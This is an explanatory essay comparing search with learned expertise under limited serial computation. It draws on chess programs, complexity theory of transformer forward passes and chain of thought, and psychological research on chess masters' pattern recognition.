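# Can expertise replace search when serial computation is limited?

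## What are search and expertise, and what does it mean to compute in few steps?

Search means choosing an action by generating several possible futures, comparing them, and taking the action that leads to the best one. A chess player who works through "if I take the bishop, she takes my rook" for one candidate move after another is searching. Expertise is the result of earlier learning that lets an experienced person or a trained program find a good action with little or no working out. Most skilled decisions use both, but search tends to need many steps one after another, and some systems can take only a few. A human brain with one second to choose a move is limited in this way because each neuron is slow, even though billions of them work at once. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, also has few sequential steps available when it produces a single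 word.

Most of the examples below come from chess, where the rules are exact and where researchers have written both searching and non-searching programs.

### Searching a game tree

Shannon (1950) gives a small example in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, so nine positions can arise. A rule scores each position, with higher scores better for White. Black moves last and will pick the reply with the lowest score. The lowest score Black can reach is +1 after one of White's moves, −7 after another and −6 after the third. White therefore plays the move worth +1 and disregards any higher-scoring positions, because Black can avoid them.

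The branching diagram of moves and replies is called a game tree. The procedure is called minimax because it alternates between taking the maximum and the minimum from one level to the next. On a deeper tree, the same procedure scores the positions at the far end, then passes the scores back up one level at a time to the current move.

Looking further ahead is hard because the number of positions grows exponentially. If every position offers b moves and the program looks d single moves ahead (a single move being a move by one side), the tree has b^d end positions. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) puts b at around 35 for the middle of a chess game. Looking two single moves ahead then means 1,225 end positions, four (two turns for each player) means about 1.5 million, and six means 1.8 billion. Shannon, assuming 30 legal moves per position and a game of 40 turns, estimated roughly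 10^120 possible lines of play from the opening position. A machine checking one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

Programs can skip much of this. Suppose White already has a move worth +1, and the program finds that Black can answer a second move with a reply worth −7. The program can skip Black's other replies to the second move, because White will not play it. Alpha-beta search applies this reasoning throughout the tree. If it examines moves in the best possible order, it evaluates only about the square root of the full number of end positions, or 2,449 instead of 1.5 million in the four-move case. The number still grows exponentially, but the program can search about twice as deep with the same amount of work.

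### Evaluation functions and policies

Programs can't follow most lines to the end of the game, so they have to stop somewhere and score an unfinished position. They do this with an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without looking at what follows from it. Shannon's version counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts Black's total from White's, and adds small corrections for weak pawns and for the number of legal moves each side has. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop, and the other pieces are equal, the score is +2 before corrections.

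Rules like this are heuristics, which take little computation and are usually right, but not always. Shannon pointed out that the function obviously fails halfway through an exchange of queens, when White is nine points ahead only until Black recaptures on the next move. So he applied the function only to quiet positions and used search to work through exchanges.

How much search a game needs depends on how good its evaluation function can be. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon gives a complete rule for the game, which uses the pile sizes written in binary, one under another. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move loses against correct play; otherwise that player can win. For example, piles of 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101, 110) have two ones in every column, so the player about to move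 loses. Anyone who knows the rule can play perfectly by checking one move ahead, however many matches there are. Nobody has found a comparable rule for chess, and Shannon doubted that anybody would.

A policy maps a situation directly to an action, or to probabilities over actions, without scoring positions. "Play the first legal move on the list" is a very bad policy. At the other extreme, Shannon imagined a dictionary that lists the correct move for every possible position. It would play perfect chess with one look-up per move, but it would need about 10^43 entries. A neural network used as a policy falls between these extremes. It is far too small to store the dictionary, so it has to rely on regularities that carry over to new positions.

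An evaluation function also gives a program a kind of policy. The program scores the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best score. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, count this as searchless play because the move comes from the network's outputs alone and the program builds no tree of further moves and replies. Under a stricter definition, it could be called a search one move deep.

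### Monte Carlo tree search, and learning from search

Monte Carlo tree search uses estimates of which moves look promising to decide where the tree should grow. In the classic form that Plaat describes, the program repeats a cycle of four operations, typically 1,000 to 10,000 times per decision:

1. Select: walk down the existing tree from the current position, favouring moves that have won often so far, with some allowance for moves that have had few tries.
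2. Expand: add one new position at the end of that path.
3. Play out: make quick random moves from there until the game ends.
4. Back up: return along the path and update two counters at each position, one for visits and one for wins.

The search gives good moves a growing share of its visits, and the program finally plays a move with a high win rate or visit count.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced, replaces the random playouts with a neural network. The network takes in a position and gives two outputs: a probability p for every move (a policy) and an expected result v between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win (an evaluation function). The probabilities steer the selection and the expected result scores each new position. The program learns by playing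 against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual result of the game and π is the distribution over moves that the search settled on. The left-hand term pulls the evaluation towards what happened. The right-hand term pulls the network's immediate guess towards the verdict of a whole search, so the next search starts from a better guess.

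The idea in this second half of the training rule works without the rest of AlphaZero. A strong program searches and evaluates a great many positions, and a network learns from the results to predict the evaluation of a position it has not seen. Ruoss and colleagues call this amortised planning, after the bookkeeping term for spreading a cost over years of use. The program runs the searches once, for training, and every later decision uses what the network learned from them, with little further computation. This changes the computation as well as its timing. As Jones (2021) points out in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, a search at decision time deals with only one position, while training has to prepare for the whole range of positions that might come up.

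### Looking ahead without searching

A player can think ahead without comparing possible futures, and much of the later evidence depends on this difference. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a puzzle in which White's only winning move puts a knight where a pawn can take it. Black's only reply is to take the knight, and White then moves a rook to give checkmate.

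Suppose three players all find the knight move. Anna has met this kind of sacrifice many times and plays it because the position looks right for it. She is using recognition, which goes from a familiar pattern to a candidate move without working through the consequences. Ben uses look-ahead, in which future moves affect the present choice. He sees the knight go in, the pawn take it and the rook give mate, and he plays the knight move because the line ends in mate. Carla sees the same line, but she is the only one who searches, because she also works out where two or three other first moves would lead and compares them before choosing the knight move.

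Search always involves look-ahead, but look-ahead along a single line involves no comparison and takes much less computation. Since all three players make the same move, we can't tell from the move how each of them chose it. Similarly, a neural network could play well by using a large stock of heuristics, look-ahead, or an actual search, and telling these apart takes evidence about the computation inside the network.

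### Steps in sequence and work side by side

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, use Sudoku puzzles to explain how having to do steps in order limits speed. Suppose a hundred easy puzzles require the same total work as one very hard puzzle. A hundred helpers can finish the easy puzzles in the time one person needs for one of them. They are little use on the hard puzzle, because each blank depends on the blanks before it and ninety-nine people would have to wait.

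The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps that must happen one after another, however many helpers are available. Its width is the amount of work going on at the same time. Serial depth is a property of the task, so it can be much smaller than the number of steps one person would take. One person needs 999 additions in a row to add a thousand numbers, but 500 helpers can finish in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on. For other tasks, nobody knows a way to shorten the sequence like this, and complexity theorists have reasons to think that for some of them none exists at any feasible width. Liu and colleagues call those inherently serial problems.

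Plain minimax can search a game tree in few serial steps if it has enough processors. With 1.5 million processors, a program could score every position four moves ahead at once and pass the results up the tree in four short rounds, but each further move ahead would require 35 times as many processors. The methods that keep the tree small are more serial because they use earlier results to decide what to search next. Alpha-beta can skip a branch only after it has seen the result of another, and Monte Carlo tree search chooses where to look next using counters from earlier cycles.

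### A transformer's forward pass

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. These lists go through a stack of layers. In a typical layer, an operation named attention lets each token's list draw information from the others, and a small network then processes each list separately. After the last layer the model gives a probability for every possible next token. One such run from input to output is a forward pass. (The tokens need not be text. In the chess network that Jenner and colleagues study, they are the 64 squares of the board, and there are 15 layers.)

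Each layer performs many operations at once, but the layers run one after another, and engineers fix their number when they design the model. A hard question therefore gets as many layers as an easy one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) reports a limit for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with about 27 billion learned parameters. Even with the longest input the model accepts, no chain of elementary operations within one pass needs to be longer than 11,662. The same pass involves quadrillions of multiplications, roughly one per parameter for each of some 130,000 tokens, and most of them can run in parallel.

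Chain of thought is the way around this limit. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token joins the input for the next forward pass. Whatever the late layers have worked out can thus return to the early layers, provided that it fits into the written text. A model with 60 layers that writes 500 tokens of reasoning before its answer can run through some 30,000 layers in sequence instead of 60. Between one written token and the next, nothing has changed: there, as Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, note, the serial depth of a standard transformer remains proportional to its number of layers. Any latent planning, meaning planning inside the network's activations and not in its text, has to fit into that space or continue across tokens by way of what the model has written. (Some experimental designs feed the internal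 state itself back into the network, which would remove the restriction.)

### What a decision can draw on, and how to measure it

A decision can draw on sequential steps, on computation done in parallel (width), and on knowledge stored by earlier learning. Shannon's impossible dictionary relies almost entirely on stored knowledge, while a minimax program with a crude piece count has very little of it. A brain with a second to move, or a transformer producing one token, has few sequential steps but plenty of width and stored knowledge. The question is how far stored knowledge can replace the missing steps. In Nim it can replace them completely, because the knowledge fits into a short rule. Chess has no such rule, so we have to measure how well players and programs do with and without search.

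The usual measure is the Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0, and a player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. For a player rated 2400 against one rated 2200, d is −200, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. The conversion table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, has the same figure. Over a hundred games that could mean 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses.

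Only differences between Elo ratings matter, since adding 500 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction. A rating of 2400 in one group of players can therefore represent a quite different strength from 2400 in another. For this reason, Ruoss and colleagues warn against comparing ratings from their tournament between programs with ratings from Lichess, a website where their network also played. Jones adds that the system assumes a player who beats the stronger of two opponents will do at least as well against the weaker. That assumption fails in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where Elo ratings would be worthless.

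## Why is step-by-step planning hard for a parallel system?

People can name a familiar object in a picture about half a second after they see it. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to react to its inputs, so the brain has time for only about a hundred neural steps in a row. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made this argument in 1982, and *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) calls it the hundred-step rule. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for similar tasks and were much less general, so the brain could hardly be running such programs.

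Feldman and colleagues illustrate the alternative with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube in which either of two corners can seem nearest. The 26 simple units in their model stand for possible readings of the corners, the edges and the whole cube. Units excite those they fit with and inhibit those they contradict, and all of them keep updating until the network settles on one consistent reading. Thomas and McClelland (2025) write in *Connectionist Models of Cognition* that neural-network models of the mind grew out of observations like this, which show that large networks of simple elements can solve some complex tasks in a modest number of sequential steps.

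Even a brain can run out of neurons for parallel processing. Feldman and colleagues estimate that it has about 10^11 neurons, and that over a million cells carry signals from each retina. A separate unit for every line between two points on the retina would therefore take about 5 × 10^11 units, five times the number of neurons in the brain.

The figure of a hundred depends on what counts as a step. A neuron can add up signals from thousands of others at once, but the measure that gives Gemma 3 27B a depth of at most 11,662 counts operations that each combine only two numbers. By that measure, a sum over 4,000 inputs is 12 operations deep, so a hundred neural steps are more than a thousand operations deep. Half a second of brain activity may well be shallower than one pass of the language model, though neurons probably do more than add.

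Deliberate thought is slower still. In a common laboratory task, a person presses a key according to the pitch of a tone, then presses another according to a letter that appears a fraction of a second after the tone. The sooner the letter follows the tone, the longer the person takes to respond to the letter. Many psychologists think this delay comes from a bottleneck, where the brain can hear and see at the same time but selects only one response at a time. Others think the two tasks share a limited capacity. Long practice can also shrink the delay a great deal, so the evidence supports little more than the claim that deliberate thought proceeds roughly one step at a time. A chess player with one second to move can consciously work through a few moves at most, while the brain goes through about two hundred neural steps.

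### Circuit depth and P-completeness

Complexity theorists describe computations as circuits to work out which problems need many steps in a row. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate swaps 0 and 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. With one processor per gate, the running time is proportional to the depth, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much serial computation a task needs by the depth of the shallowest feasible circuit.

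The word "feasible" matters because a fairly shallow circuit can answer any yes-or-no question about n bits by comparing the input simultaneously with every possible input for which the answer is yes. This is Shannon's dictionary in another form, and it can take about a million comparisons for 20 bits and 10^30 for 100 bits. The circuit stays shallow, but its width can grow exponentially with n. Theorists therefore allow only circuits whose size grows polynomially with the input length, such as n² or n³, and ask how fast the depth has to grow.

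A problem is in TC0 if circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve it. The gates may have any number of inputs and may include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Constant depth means the circuit for a million inputs has no more layers than the one for a hundred. Adding, multiplying and sorting numbers are all in TC0. In the larger class TC, the depth may grow as a fixed power of the logarithm of the input length. For a million inputs, the base-2 logarithm is about 20 and its square about 400, so these circuits are very shallow for their size.

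P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer, working one step at a time, can solve in a polynomial number of steps. It contains everything in TC. Liu and colleagues define an inherently serial problem as one outside TC, and they are mainly interested in those inside P.

The standard candidate for a problem that is hard to parallelize is the Circuit Value Problem, which is to compute a circuit's output from its wiring diagram and inputs. A computer can put the gates in order and evaluate them one after another, so the problem is in P. Nobody knows how to skip far ahead for every possible diagram, because each gate may depend on the ones before it. The problem is also P-complete, which means that a procedure that takes little computation can translate any problem in P into a wiring diagram with inputs. If the Circuit Value Problem had shallow circuits of polynomial size, every problem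 in P would have them too.

P-complete problems can look simple. Liu and colleagues mention Rule 110, which updates a row of black and white cells in steps. Each cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so eight cases define the whole rule. Yet as far as anyone knows, the only general way to find a cell's colour a thousand steps later is to work through the steps in between.

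### What fits into one forward pass

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers without first writing out intermediate steps. Their precision limit is about log n bits per number for an input of n tokens, or about 17 bits for 100,000 tokens. Real models typically use 16 or 32.

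The proof works because a transformer layer consists of weighted sums over the tokens and small calculations on short numbers, and circuits with majority gates can do both in constant depth. A fixed number of such layers still has constant depth, however long the input is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that models with fixed precision fall within the smaller class AC0, whose circuits have no majority gates. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results on transformers without chain of thought place them inside TC0.

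If TC0 is smaller than P, no transformer of this kind can solve the Circuit Value Problem in one pass for inputs of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal also list AI planning, the general task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal, among the problems these transformers can't solve. That limit doesn't depend on an unproved assumption, but it has little to do with the need to compute in sequence, because serial computers have no known polynomial-time method for general planning either.

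Engineers accept the limit because a parallel model needs far fewer sequential steps in training. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. In training, the model can process all the tokens at once, which takes 96 layer-steps in sequence. Writing the same text one token at a time takes 3,145,728. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

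### What written steps add

Suppose someone repeatedly rearranges five cups and then asks for the final order. Five cups have 120 possible orders, and a person can keep track by remembering the current one. To answer in a single forward pass for any number of rearrangements, a transformer would need a constant-depth method, and complexity theorists widely conjecture that no polynomial-size one exists. A table of every possible sequence of n rearrangements would need 120^n entries, or about 6 × 10^20 for ten rearrangements. With chain of thought, the model can write down the order after each rearrangement, so each forward pass has to apply only one.

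Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the number of tokens it writes before answering:

| Tokens written, for an input of length n | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | None outside TC0 |
| About log n | None outside L, the problems that need only about log n bits of working memory |
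| About n | Among others, following any system with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly those in P |

The results in the last two rows assume a slightly modified transformer. Li and colleagues similarly prove that a constant-depth transformer that writes T tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. The circuit can have any depth, because the model can evaluate the gates one after another.

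Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder) is easy to do in parallel, and one layer was enough for the simplest version, deciding whether a sum is odd or even, without chain of thought (written intermediate steps). The other three tasks were combining permutations, squaring a number repeatedly, and the Circuit Value Problem. On these, models without chain of thought needed many layers or failed, while models with it succeeded once the number of layers passed a small threshold.

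However, not all sequential steps are equally useful. Diffusion image generators refine a noisy picture over many rounds, but Liu and colleagues prove that the whole procedure stays in TC0, no matter how many rounds it runs, if the network inside is in TC0, is well trained and produces an output of fixed size.

### Following a chain of pointers

Some long chains have shortcuts. Suppose each item in a list points to one other item, and the task is to start at A and follow eight pointers. If A points to B, B to C and so on, the obvious method takes eight steps to reach I.

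With one processor per item, three rounds are enough. In each round, every item copies the pointer of the item it points to. A's pointer moves from B to C, then to E, then to I. A can jump to E in the second round because C's pointer moved from D to E in the first, and to I in the third because E's pointer reached I in the second. So the items in the middle have to update their pointers before it is known which of them A will need.

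After r rounds, every pointer covers 2^r of the original links. To follow k links, we write k in binary and take one jump for each 1. Thirteen links, for example, take jumps of 8, 4 and 1. We can take each jump as soon as the doubling produces it, so following k links takes about log k rounds, or ten for a thousand links. But this takes more total work. In a list of a million items, ten rounds require about ten million pointer updates, while the serial method would read only a thousand pointers.

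Doubling works because a jump over a thousand links takes no more room to store than a single link, since each is stored as the name of one item. The Circuit Value Problem has no such compact summary. A table describing the effect of many layers of gates on a layer of 100 values would need an entry for each of the 2^100 combinations.

This also explains why about log n written tokens add so little. Each round of doubling has to pass on all the updated pointers, but a written token has room for only one. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly on its internal lists of numbers, keeps everything from one round to the next. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that such a model can do any deterministic computation that chain of thought can do in the same number of iterations, and strictly more when the number of iterations grows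 as log n.

An ordinary transformer could in principle use some of its layers for doubling, since attention is well suited to looking things up. Experiments on graphs have tested whether training produces such a method. The order of the text can also limit this method, because a token in a language model can draw only on earlier tokens, so an item may be unable to read a pointer that comes later in the input. Chen and colleagues used this restriction in a 2024 result. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) summarises the result as showing that composition tasks with more steps than the model has layers are exponentially harder for a transformer, and that chain of thought can make them exponentially easier.

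### Expanding a full game tree

With enough processors, minimax needs few serial steps. Finding the best of 35 moves by comparing them in pairs takes six rounds, so backing up the scores from 20 single moves ahead takes about 120 rounds, plus the time to run the evaluation function. But the tree has 35^20, or about 7.6 × 10^30, end positions.

Even if each of a brain's 10^11 neurons could score one position by itself, which is a very generous assumption, there would be enough neurons to look seven single moves ahead (64 billion positions) but not eight (2.3 trillion).

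A program can also use parallel computation in place of serial computation to predict one long course of events. As Liu and colleagues note, it could guess whole courses at random and check every step of each guess in parallel. However, the expected number of guesses needed to find one that is consistent throughout grows exponentially with the length of the course.

### Planning when outcomes are uncertain

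In chess a move has a definite result. Many other decisions don't, and the usual model for those is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability p(s′ | s, a) that state s′ comes next. The planner wants the policy with the highest expected total reward. One method works backwards. If V_t(s) is the best expected total with t steps to go, then

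V_t(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V_(t−1)(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. A computer can update all the states side by side, but it needs the values for t − 1 steps before it can find those for t, so a plan of a thousand steps takes a thousand rounds.

If the result of every action is certain, a planner can avoid working one step at a time by repeatedly doubling the length of its plans. It first tabulates the best reward for going from each state to each other state in one step. The best two-step route from s to s′ goes through the halfway state that gives the highest sum of two one-step rewards. Applying the same operation to the two-step table gives the table for four steps, then eight. With 1,000 states, each round takes about a billion additions, all of which can run in parallel, and ten rounds cover plans of 1,024 steps.

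This method doesn't work when outcomes depend on chance. The planner chooses what to do next after seeing which state it has reached at the halfway point, and the right choice depends on how good all the later states are. One number per pair of states can't summarise that. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy in a Markov decision process is P-complete, while the version without chance can be solved quickly in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the P-completeness result to suggest that a network of limited depth would have difficulty doing much planning within one forward pass.

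Liu and colleagues' Serial Scaling Hypothesis is more general. It states that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and the simulation of physical systems, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. Their main theoretical support on decision-making is a theorem about policies that need only be roughly good.

Liu and colleagues start from a circuit that contains only AND and OR gates. A gate is live if it outputs 1. Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis proved in 1988 that even estimating the depth of the deepest live gate to within a constant factor is P-complete. Liu and colleagues turn this estimate into a decision. An agent sees the circuit and a separate chain of k live gates, and its first move commits it to either the circuit or the chain. It then picks gates, at most one per time step. At the end it receives the depth of the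 deepest gate it picked, or nothing if any gate it picked outputs 0. The right first move therefore depends on whether the circuit has a live gate deeper than k.

If TC is smaller than P, no shallow, parallel policy can always earn at least a tenth, or any other fraction, of the best possible reward. If one could, we could run it in parallel on the same circuit paired with chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 gates and so on, and find the length at which it starts choosing the chain. A circuit of 1,000 gates would need only eleven chains. The switching length would give the depth of the deepest live gate to within a constant factor, so a P-complete problem would have a fast parallel solution. The theorem also covers an agent that scores the possible next states with a parallel evaluation function and moves to the highest-scoring one.

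Liu and colleagues cite other teams' experiments in support of the hypothesis. When one team trained networks to control a simulated humanoid body, a network of 8 layers with 256 units each did better than one of 4 layers with 4,096 units each. In mathematics, language models with a fixed number of tokens did better by writing one long chain of reasoning than by writing several short ones and taking a majority vote. These results fit the hypothesis but are weaker evidence than the theorem, because deeper networks may simply learn better and a vote among independent attempts is a rather poor use of parallel computation.

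### How far the theorems reach

Most of these limits depend on separations between complexity classes that nobody had proved when the papers appeared. Liu and colleagues note that their division between parallel and serial problems would disappear if TC equaled P. Limits are hard to prove even for modest tasks. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies how a student's mastery of topics passes along a tree of prerequisites, and leaves open whether TC0 circuits in general, and therefore transformers, can compute this process.

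Wide agreement among experts is also less reassuring than it used to be. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a popular conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that he lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95% in response, then raised it to 96% when both companies proved an algebraic relative of that conjecture. P versus NP was still open in late November, and Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, had judged that none of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October brought a solution closer. The separate conjecture that TC differs from P may well be true, but it is reasonable to be a little less confident in it than before.

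The theorems also concern what happens as inputs grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when inputs are small. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that, to apply a long series of functions to one of n items, a single transformer layer needs a number of written steps that grows at least as fast as √(n/(Hdp)), where H is the number of attention heads, d the length of each token's list of numbers and p their precision in bits. For a layer with 32 heads, lists of 4,096 numbers and 16 bits, Hdp is about two million. Ignoring the formula's unknown constant, the bound requires more than one step only when there are more than about two million items.

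A problem counts as hard even if its hard instances are rare. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may handle most instances that come up in practice. In chess, for example, when a player takes a queen, the best reply is often to take back, and finding it doesn't require deep calculation.

Approximate answers can help too, despite the theorem about policies. Many planning problems discount future rewards, so a reward t steps away counts for, say, 0.9^t of its value. Everything beyond the fiftieth step then makes up at most about 0.5% of the greatest possible total, so a planner can stop there and lose little, however long the process goes on. This shortcut fails for the circuit-and-chain problem because the whole reward arrives at the end.

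This theory largely doesn't apply to ordinary chess. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n-by-n board is EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed to decide who wins from a given position grows exponentially with the size of the board. This limit needs no unproved assumption, but it concerns the total work required, so it applies equally to serial and parallel computers. Ordinary chess has only one board size. Shannon's dictionary would cover it completely, and a theory of growing inputs can't be used to work out how much smaller than that dictionary a good player can be.

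Finally, expertise offers a way around the theorem about policies. Definitions of TC usually require that a simple procedure can produce the circuit for each input length, because otherwise a designer could build the results of years of serial work into the wiring. Training does something similar. It can take months, with each adjustment to the network depending on earlier ones, and produce a policy that runs in a few steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. But such preparation only helps with what future situations have in common. In the circuit-and-chain problem, each new circuit arrives with the question, so there may be little to prepare. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis even showed that when an agent can't observe the full state, there is most likely no efficient way to carry out the best policy in general, regardless of preparation. Chess players are better placed to prepare,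 because the rules and starting position never change and many patterns of pieces recur across games.

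## How does recognition give a chess expert a good move?

Only a tiny fraction of the positions in Shannon's dictionary are likely to occur in master games. *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that specifying one of these takes at most 50 bits, compared with 143 bits for any legal position. That is at most about 10^15 positions, out of about 10^43. These are still far too many to learn one by one, so a player has to learn parts of positions that recur from game to game.

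William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed in 1973 that chess masters remember tens of thousands of such parts and what to do about them. They built on experiments that Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master, ran in the 1940s.

### From a familiar pattern to a move

Chase and Simon called a familiar group of pieces a chunk. A typical chunk is a king near the corner with a rook beside it and three pawns in front. An experienced player sees the group as one thing, much as a reader sees a word without spelling it out.

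In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) explain that a chunk in long-term memory works like the "if" part of an if-then rule. When pieces on the board match the chunk, the "then" part brings a move or plan to mind. For example, a pawn is isolated if its side has no pawns on the neighbouring files (the columns of the board). No pawn can then drive away an enemy piece directly in front of it, so a player who recognises an opponent's isolated pawn may think of putting a knight on that square.

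The player then imagines the move and recognizes new chunks in the resulting position, which bring a reply to mind. The player imagines that reply and repeats the process until reaching a position that looks clearly good or bad. The player therefore uses recognition both to find candidate moves and to help judge positions, the two functions of AlphaZero's network.

Recognition doesn't require many steps in a row. In principle, 16 yes-or-no tests are enough to tell apart the 50,000 chunks a master is usually estimated to know, and neurons can check many chunks at once. The estimate comes from computer simulations by Simon and Kevin Gilmartin, which gave a range of 10,000 to 100,000. These chunks cover far more than 50,000 positions, because each position contains several of them. There are about 10^21 ways to pick five chunks out of 50,000, although most of these combinations wouldn't fit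 on one board.

### What players remember after a few seconds

If masters recognise patterns, their advantage should appear almost as soon as they see a position. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) describes a 1944 test of this. Four players looked at positions from little-known master games, usually for two to ten seconds, and tried to reproduce them from memory about half a minute later. Over 14 positions, former world champion Max Euwe and de Groot himself each scored 93%, a former champion of the city of Utrecht scored 68%, and a weaker club player scored 51%.

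After looking at a position for five seconds, Euwe placed all 22 pieces correctly. He partly worked out where they were. He remembered that the black king had no free square, so a piece had to be on a certain square next to it. He had also noticed a possible move for Black, which turned out to be the only winning one. De Groot reports that good moves often "pop up of their own accord" in these first seconds.

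Another position contained a mistake, a black pawn where there should have been a bishop. De Groot had a better memory of what the pieces could do than of where they stood. He felt sure that Black had a bishop and tried to work out where it was. He ruled out one square because a bishop there would have attacked his pawn, and another because it would have stopped Black from castling.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested whether masters simply have better memories by using random positions as well as real ones. A master, a strong club player and a beginner each looked at real middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces for five seconds, then placed about 16, 8 and 4 pieces correctly from memory, respectively. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions, and the master had no advantage.

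Chase and Simon identified the chunks by timing how fast the players put pieces on the board. Pieces that followed each other within two seconds often protected one another, stood side by side or were of the same kind. After a longer pause, such relations were usually about as common as chance would predict. Over three quarters of the master's chunks were rows of linked pawns, castled kings with their defenders, or clusters of pieces of one colour. In middle-game positions, his first chunk contained 3.8 pieces on average and the beginner's 2.4. He also remembered more chunks, 7.7 against 5.3, which was surprising because the theory assumed that everybody can hold about the same number in short-term memory.

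*Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) corrected the result for random positions. It collected 13 experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest group remembered more randomly placed pieces than the weakest. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, which had only three players. The advantage is small, about one extra piece for every 400 Elo points, compared with five on real positions.

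A small advantage on random boards fits the theory better than no advantage, because a player with more chunks in memory is more likely to find one that has arisen there by chance. Gobet and Simon's computer simulations show the same effect. Knowing the geometry of the board well may also help.

These experiments are good evidence that masters know a great many patterns, but much weaker evidence that they find their moves through these patterns, because remembering a position is a different task from choosing a move.

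### Template theory and its computer models

The original theory had two weaknesses. It assumed that storing a new chunk in long-term memory takes about eight seconds, yet players who have seen a position briefly can still reproduce most of it after doing another task. Also, a chunk of three or four pieces seems too small to represent a plan.

Fernand Gobet and Simon responded with template theory. A template is a large chunk, developed through frequent use, with a fixed core and open slots for details that vary. A template for a familiar opening might fix most of the pawns and leave a slot for one bishop's position. Filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second. Chase and Simon had also underestimated the size of chunks, partly because a player's hand can pick up only a few pieces at a time. When Gobet and Simon repeated the experiment on a computer, they found chunks averaging up to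 17 pieces among masters and grandmasters.

Templates can hold moves, plans and evaluations, and can lead to other templates. In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) gives the example of a position from a well-known opening that reminds the player of an endgame it often leads to. The player can then think about the endgame without imagining every move in between. This jump saves serial steps much as the doubled pointers in the last section do, except that the player has learned it beforehand through years of practice.

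Two computer models make the theory more precise. One of them, CHREST, models perception and memory. It predicts that players will remember much less of a position if every piece stands on a corner where four squares meet, because the model has to move the pieces back to the centres of their squares one at a time before it can recognise any chunks. In *Mental Imagery and Chunks*, Gobet tested this on 36 players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, and their recall did drop sharply. CHREST also indirectly implies that stronger players should notice promising moves sooner, because they have more patterns with moves attached.

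SEARCH, the other model, adds calculation. In *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (Gobet, 1997), templates help a player store information quickly, search from template to template as well as from move to move, and restore an imagined position that is fading from memory. The model therefore predicts that stronger players look slightly further ahead on average, even though recognition guides their choice of moves.

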